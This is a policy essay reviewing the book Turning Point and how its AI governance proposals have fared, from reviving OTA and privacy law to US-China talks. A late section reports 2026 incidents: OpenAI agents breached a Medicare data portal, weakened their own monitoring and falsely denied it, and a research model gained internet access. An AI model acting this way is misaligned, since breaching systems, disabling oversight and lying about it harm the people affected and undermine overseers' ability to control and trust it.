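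The idea had political support before Turning Point appeared. House Democrats proposed $6 million for the office in 2019 (Cahlink, 2019, *Democrats may revive think tank that Gingrich killed*). Two Democratic presidential candidates, Elizabeth Warren and Andrew Yang, endorsed its return, but Congress did not restart it.

The latest attempt began on October 29, 2026, when four House Democrats and one Republican, Jay Obernolte, introduced a bill to rebuild it as the Congressional Office of Technology. One sponsor, Sean Casten, said he could judge energy technologies himself but lacked the same expertise in cybersecurity or gene drives (U.S. Representative Don Beyer, *Reps. Takano, Beyer, Casten, Foster, and Obernolte Lead Bipartisan Coalition*, 2026). The office would have to answer questions within two weeks, and its staff could include scientists on leave from universities or industry for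 up to a year. Will reported in *Another bipartisan push to reboot Congress' tech expertise office is underway* (2026) that the bill specified no funding and had about two months to pass. Similar bills had failed in earlier Congresses.

Reopening OTA may not require a new law. Congress defunded it but never repealed the law that created it, as the R Street Institute letter pointed out, so an appropriation would be enough. The letter asked for $20 million, compared with the equivalent of $48 million in today's money that OTA received in its last full year.

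It is harder to say whether Congress needs a separate office. In his brief, West dismisses three substitutes but leaves out the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, which by then had its own technology assessment team. *Science, Technology, and Democracy*, from Harvard's Ash Center, recommends having both, with different specialties. The November letter's signatories say that GAO's culture and mission prevent it from doing OTA's job, but they give no example of a question it failed to answer. The bill's two-week deadline and one-year staff would help a member preparing for a vote but seem less suited to the "sustained analysis" West wanted.

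Turning Point also proposed that federal agencies have advisory boards made up of people with a stake in how the agencies use AI. Without them, officials might not hear from those people until a system had already caused trouble. Agencies now have AI governance boards, which the Trump administration kept from the Biden rules, according to Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy*. But these boards consist of senior officials, so outsiders with a stake, such as benefits applicants, have no seat. The national committee that West and Allen wanted in 2018 came closer to being realized. Congress created a National AI Advisory Committee, with members from outside government, in a defense bill that became law in January 2021.

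### The research cloud and the privacy law

Training a large AI model takes more computing power than most universities can afford, which leaves much of the research to big companies. West and Allen recommended a national research cloud, a shared pool of computing for academics and other technical experts. In June 2020, a month before the book came out, members of Congress had introduced legislation to plan one, and it passed as part of the same defense bill. The National Science Foundation opened a pilot, the National AI Research Resource, in January 2024, using government systems along with computing power and other resources donated by companies. In 2025 it invited bids to run a permanent operations center. The pilot has given researchers access, but it depends, awkwardly, on donations from the companies whose dominance it was meant to offset.

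On privacy, Turning Point recommended moving beyond "notice and consent," in which a company publishes a long policy and the customer clicks to accept it. Few people read these policies, and refusing usually means going without the service. Rules on data sharing would limit what the company could do even if the customer had accepted its policy.

At the launch in August 2020, West predicted that if Democrats won the presidency and both houses of Congress, "there will be a national privacy law." (The transcript attributes this to Allen, but Allen speaks next and says he is adding to it.) West also thought competition reform and legislation against bias in technology were possible. Democrats won all three, and in July 2022 a House committee approved the American Data Privacy and Protection Act by 53 to 2. It would have limited companies to collecting the data they needed, barred discriminatory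 uses of data, and required large companies to assess the impact of their algorithms.

The bill never reached a vote in the full House. Nancy Pelosi, the Democratic speaker, objected that it would weaken protections in California, whose law it would have overridden. Maria Cantwell, the Democrat who chaired the relevant Senate committee, thought its enforcement was too weak. Disagreements among Democrats were enough to stop the bill, although West had treated party control as the main obstacle. Cantwell and a House Republican proposed another bill in 2024, which also failed, and Congress has yet to pass a comprehensive privacy law. Some states have passed their own laws, which makes it harder to settle whether a federal law should override them, because more states now have a law to defend.

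### Training, internet access and malicious use

West expected workers to need new skills at 30, 40, 50 and 60, and told Fitch that employers could provide courses or pay for them. Public support for education mostly stops at around age 25. West did not say who would pay for workers with no employer willing to provide or fund training, though they probably need it most.

Internet access has received far more money. The 2021 infrastructure law provided about $42 billion to extend broadband to places without it. But a separate subsidy that helped poorer households pay their internet bills ran out of money in 2024, and extending broadband does little for families who cannot afford it.

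West wanted tougher penalties for malicious uses of AI and singled out deepfakes, which are realistic fake images or recordings of people. He admitted that it is generally difficult to ban harmful uses without also restricting legitimate ones. The Take It Down Act, a 2025 federal law, made it a crime to publish intimate images of someone without their consent, including AI-generated ones. The offense is narrow enough that it doesn't affect most legitimate uses of the same software.

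### Democracies, China and Russia

Turning Point called for a community of democracies that would use AI responsibly. At the launch, Allen said it should center on an agreement between the United States and the EU on values, regulation and data standards, and named South Korea, Japan, Taiwan, Australia, Singapore and India as other partners. He wanted the result to be more attractive than what China was offering. West thought developing countries would be crucial and that the United States had given China an opening by neglecting them. The closest thing to such a treaty is the Council of Europe's convention on AI, human rights and democracy, which the United States and the EU both signed in September 2024. It gives governments wide discretion in how they deal with private companies and does not apply to national defense.

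That leaves out the subject on which Allen most wanted talks with rival countries. He noted that countries with opposed political systems had managed to negotiate limits on chemical weapons. West thought such deals could address the worry that regulation at home would give less scrupulous countries an advantage.

The United States and China have since begun to discuss AI. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons, which was close to Allen's position. Axios (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that Washington announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents after a summit in September 2026. Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans must always be involved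 in military decisions made with AI. However, Voice of America (2026), in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, found no such agreement in the written statements.

This is still far from the model of the Chemical Weapons Convention, which defines what countries may not possess, requires them to declare their stocks, and provides for inspections. Inspectors can count missiles or test a tank for nerve agent, but a drone that waits for a human order may look identical to one that does not, and its owner can change the software after an inspection. An unwritten promise about human involvement also leaves open whether approving a list of a hundred targets in a minute would count as involvement. Russia, which Allen expected to show the least restraint, took no part in the talks.

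## How did policymakers and reviewers respond, and have the book's assumptions held?

In April 2021, nine months after Turning Point came out, Sanjay Patnaik, who directed a research center at Brookings, asked Allen how policymakers had responded to the book and to AI. "Oh, yes, they're taking it very seriously," Allen said, according to the Brookings transcript. He said companies and policymakers used ELSI, short for ethical, legal and societal implications, as a guide to new applications. He added that many readers had told him the book made them understand that AI "left unto itself" was a potential problem. He named none of these readers and mentioned no bill or agency rule that drew on the book.

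This is weak evidence of influence. Allen may have meant only that policymakers took AI seriously. ELSI is also much older than the book, since the Human Genome Project set up a research program under that name in 1990.

Later in the conversation, West gave the more specific example of the European Commission's proposed AI Act, published that day. He said it would "pick up on a recommendation that we make in our book," because it asked companies to assess the risks of their AI much as an impact statement would. But the Commission had outlined mandatory checks on high-risk AI in February 2020, five months before the book appeared, and Canada had adopted impact assessments for its federal agencies in 2019. The resemblance shows that West and Allen had similar ideas to others working on the problem, but it doesn't show that the Commission had read their book.

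### The trail in Congress

West himself brought the book to Congress on September 10, 2020, when he testified to the House Budget Committee about AI and jobs. He named it at the start of his testimony, according to the transcript (House Budget Committee's *Machines, Artificial Intelligence, and the Workforce* (2021)). A footnote in his written testimony, *Statement of Darrell M. West* (2020), referred members to the book for more detail. The footnote also cited his earlier book, *The Future of Work*, which was closer to the subject of the hearing.

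The committee's senior Republican, Steve Womack, thought the members should have been discussing the deficit. The first questioner, Brendan Boyle, asked about a point that another witness, the economist Daron Acemoglu, had made about taxing labor and capital.

West's testimony did influence a paper that the committee's Democratic staff published that November, *With Smart Federal Policies and Investments, Artificial Intelligence Can Transform Our Economy* (2020). The staff used his words as headings. They credited him with the idea that workers should keep their health and retirement benefits when they change jobs, though he had credited it to two other analysts. They also repeated his case for community colleges, vocational courses and apprenticeships. This is the best evidence that either author influenced an official text, but the staff cited West as a witness, their paper did not represent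 the views of all the committee's Democrats, and the ideas they took from him were about work.

The staff paper also linked to a March 2020 proposal for a national research cloud from Stanford University's institute for human-centered AI. Turning Point had recommended a national research cloud too, so Congress could have found the idea in more than one place.

The Business Roundtable, an association of chief executives, cited the 2018 Brookings report twice in *Artificial Intelligence*, a paper on the website of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). One citation supports a definition of AI and the other a list of benefits, such as safer cities and better access for people with disabilities. None of the paper's five recommendations cites the report. The paper's latest dated source is from September 2018, so the paper almost certainly predates the book. It records what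 a business lobby told NIST and is not evidence of the agency's own views.

Web searches for hearings and agency papers that cite Turning Point turn up only West's own testimony. The searches did not separately cover bills or reports from the Congressional Research Service and the Government Accountability Office, which might cite the book. No official is known to have credited the book with a law or rule.

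### Endorsements and press

The endorsement closest to government came from Robert Work, who wrote "Highly recommended!" on the book's Brookings page. Work had left his post as deputy secretary of defense in 2017 but still had some influence as vice chair of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress had created to advise it. His comment shows that a well-placed person liked the book, but publishers collect such praise to sell books, and Work did not say which proposals he would adopt.

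The other endorsements came from the CNN anchor Jake Tapper and two prominent AI researchers, Oren Etzioni and Fei-Fei Li. Li co-directed the Stanford institute that had called for the research cloud, so on that proposal at least, she may have influenced the book rather than the reverse.

Much of the early publicity came from Brookings. Wittes called West and Allen "my two bosses" at the end of his podcast, and Nicol Turner Lee, who moderated the launch, joked that she would plead the Fifth if she made a mistake in front of her bosses. Wittes still asked some hard questions, but neither interview was an independent test of the book.

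Outside Brookings, Forbes ran a favorable review in August 2020, and the German Marshall Fund, another Washington policy organization, hosted West for a book talk, *Policymaking in the Era of Artificial Intelligence*. Katie Malone of MeriTalk, a government technology news site, reported the launch and the calls for impact statements and a new Office of Technology Assessment, but included no response from any official. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers summarized the April 2021 conversation in *The Brookings Institution Hosts Conversation on Artificial Intelligence and Policymaking*. It paraphrased Allen's remark as a statement that policymakers recognized the urgency of "comprehensive AI regulation," which is stronger than what he said, and it added no new evidence.

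### What the reviewers thought was missing

Scholars reviewed the book favorably. Hemphill called it well researched and thought legislatures should consider its recommendations. Robles and Mallinson praised its "broad scope" and its account of the state of AI. Victor Kilanko also reviewed it, for the *Journal of Policy Analysis and Management* in 2022.

Hemphill's main complaint in his Cato Institute review was that West and Allen did not discuss the technology industry's economic power and political influence. He thought this power and influence were a large part of why Americans distrusted the industry. He also doubted that companies' records on privacy, security and competition would reassure anyone who hoped they would do better with AI.

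The complaint is a little too broad on economics. Hemphill himself reports that the book called for enforcing existing laws against anticompetitive practices. Outside the book, West told Fitch that the growing market share of leading e-commerce companies could hurt small businesses, and he called for "significant and appropriate regulatory reform." His congressional testimony described, without quite endorsing, a proposal by David Cicilline, who chaired the House antitrust subcommittee, to stop companies from selling goods in online marketplaces they run. West also told Fitch that China's few dominant companies could pool huge amounts of data, which might give it an advantage in AI. He did not say whether this possible benefit of size mattered more than the dangers he saw at home.

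Acemoglu went further at the same hearing, arguing that a handful of companies with small workforces had steered technology toward replacing people and that the tax code encouraged them. He estimated that the effective tax rate was over 25 percent on labor and about 5 percent on equipment and software. He wanted to even out those rates, limit the dominance of the biggest companies, and direct public research money toward technology that helps workers. He agreed with West that the outcome was a matter of choice, but spent more time on who was making the choices.

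Hemphill's objection about political influence seems right, and it is serious because the book argues that public policy will decide AI's future. If companies can shape that policy, the argument is incomplete. In August 2025, investors and executives, including OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, launched a political fund called Leading the Future with more than $100 million to support candidates who favored lighter regulation of AI. Turning Point lists good rules but does not explain how to pass them over that kind of opposition.

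Robles and Mallinson were concerned that the book says governments must balance innovation with regulation but doesn't prescribe how. Fitch quoted the book's advice to "drop the outmoded mantra that regulation destroys innovation," but Allen himself warned in 2021 that the wrong rules could strangle innovation.

West proposed making decisions through what the book calls "distributed collaboration," in which government brings together experts from companies, universities and its own agencies to agree on standards. He used NIST as his model and gave mobile phones as an example. Companies had different approaches to cellular communication, so experts developed common standards and manufacturers built their products to meet them.

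Phones are an easy case, though, because every manufacturer gains if its phones can connect to everyone else's. A company that tests its AI for another six months may lose customers to one that doesn't, so it has a reason to argue for a weaker standard or ignore a voluntary one. The framework for managing AI risks that NIST published in 2023 is voluntary. West also praised the EU's approach of regulating riskier uses more heavily, which comes nearer to a method but still leaves open how much delay or expense a given reduction in risk is worth. Robles and Mallinson don't answer that either, since they too recommend collaboration between government and industry.

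Their other objection was that criminal justice deserved its own chapter. They found the subject covered only briefly in the chapters on defense and responsible AI, although courts and police were considering AI for sentencing, legal research and image analysis.

The omission is odd because West, on the Brookings podcast and again at the launch, called software that predicts who will commit another crime or where police should patrol the worst use of AI he had seen. The problem is that if two neighborhoods have the same amount of crime but police send twice as many patrols to one, they will probably record about twice as many crimes there. Software trained on those records will recommend keeping the patrols where they are, and the next year's records will seem to confirm that recommendation.

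A separate chapter might also have revealed a gap in the book's main remedy. A risk score that a county court uses on a few thousand defendants a year would fall far below West's threshold for an impact assessment, even though a mistake could send someone to prison.

### Are humans still in charge?

Hemphill ended his review with a list of security failures, including the ransomware attack on the Colonial Pipeline and breaches that exposed 36 billion records in the first half of 2020. He feared what hackers and authoritarian governments would do with AI but, like West and Allen, did not dwell on what AI systems might do without anyone telling them to.

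In their July 2020 interview with Wittes, West and Allen called the fear of a malevolent robot enslaving humanity "vastly overblown" and said AI would take so long to develop that people would not have to worry about such a robot for generations. They agreed with Wittes that most legitimate worries were about software that judges people, such as borrowers or defendants.

They also had a reason for confidence that did not depend on the pace of technology. At the launch, they argued that people had always dealt with the problems of new technologies through "policies, laws, and regulations." When Wittes asked who would be responsible if a Tesla crashed on autopilot, West replied that the real difficulty was the unsettled law of liability, not the technology. He was more careful with Fitch, telling him that humans would remain in control "if we take the right policy actions."

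But law controls a machine only indirectly. A court can make a carmaker pay for a crash, which gives the carmaker a reason to fix its software. This works if the company knows how. West and Allen could reasonably assume that carmakers did, but that assumption looks much less safe for the companies building the AI agents of 2026, which carry out long tasks with little supervision.

By mid-October 2026, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). In June, one of these agents breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. The government did not hear about it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister said the direct effects were minor but called the incident "completely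 unacceptable."

*OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (ABC News, 2026) describes two other cases that did less visible harm but are more troubling for the book's assumption. Agents had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the systems that monitored them, and one then falsely denied it. OpenAI said the cause might be "benign" over-persistence, meaning the agents tried too hard to finish the job, but it had no satisfying explanation. A law requiring companies to monitor their agents will not be enough on its own if the agents sometimes switch the monitoring off and the company can't say why.

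Unlike in the films, no agent took control of anything for long, and people could still stop the work. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI reported that it had paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, after a research model gained limited internet access. The company can now halt a training job's output within 35 seconds of an order. But someone has to notice the problem and give the order, so monitoring is very important.

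People were still in charge in 2026, as West and Allen expected, but mostly because a leading laboratory chose to stop work on its best models after one of them went beyond its permitted limits. This happened six years after the forecast that nobody would need to worry for generations, which was wrong.

The laboratories have since proposed limits of their own. In November 2026 Brockman and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, suggested that companies agree on a limit to how far AI may exceed human ability, and raise it only with adequate safeguards (The Next Web, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, 2026). They said they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control. They suggested using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, as the yardstick. Jared Kaplan of rival company Anthropic objected in *Measuring model capabilities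 for pacing the frontier* (2026) that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game.

Anthropic had already acted alone. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that it would delay training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment (how reliably a model does what people intend). One company can't slow the others much by waiting, and forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated in their response that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days.

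That is a good argument for the public rules West and Allen wanted, since a law can bind every company in a country. Existing law may also hinder companies from agreeing to slow down. In September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued four AI companies, claiming that their leaders' public support for a slowdown was an illegal agreement among competitors, the Associated Press reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026). Turning Point asked governments to enforce competition law against technology companies, but it did not anticipate that the companies might need permission to cooperate on caution.

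People could also lose control by giving it away. West and Allen saw this danger in war, where a commander who waits for human approval may lose to one who doesn't. At the Brookings launch, Turner Lee read a passage in which they wrote that the nature of war might change as human control diminished. Businesses and governments face a milder version of this pressure whenever a rival saves time by letting software decide. This risk seems more realistic than a robot uprising. West and Allen's confidence about AI in general is in tension with their chapter on defense.

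### The case for institutions

The argument for the book's focus on institutions is still strong. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan accept that AI is transformative and will keep improving quickly, and they take seriously the possibility that it will automate AI research. But they argue that the pace of AI's effects will depend more on how fast people and organizations change than on raw capability. They also see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and its performance on open-ended ones.

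If they are right, a hospital or a school will take years to reorganize around a model that a company built in months. That leaves time for training workers, testing systems and writing rules, which is most of what West and Allen recommended. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan also want to reform institutions, and call society's resilience the most neglected defense against AI risks. In the Medicare breach, for example, a better-protected portal might have kept out the agent and would also have been harder for a human hacker to enter.

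The argument works less well inside the laboratories, because an agent can disable its monitoring whether or not hospitals have changed their procedures. Governments need people who can examine such systems and judge whether a company's safeguards work, and West knew that governments had too few of these people. When Patnaik asked in 2021 whether the US government was ready to regulate AI, West said no. Good AI specialists could earn $1 million a year in the private sector, and most agencies could not compete. His colleague Tom Wheeler had proposed a new digital agency with its own expert staff, but West said that Brookings was still debating whether the country needed one and that it would take several years to set up.
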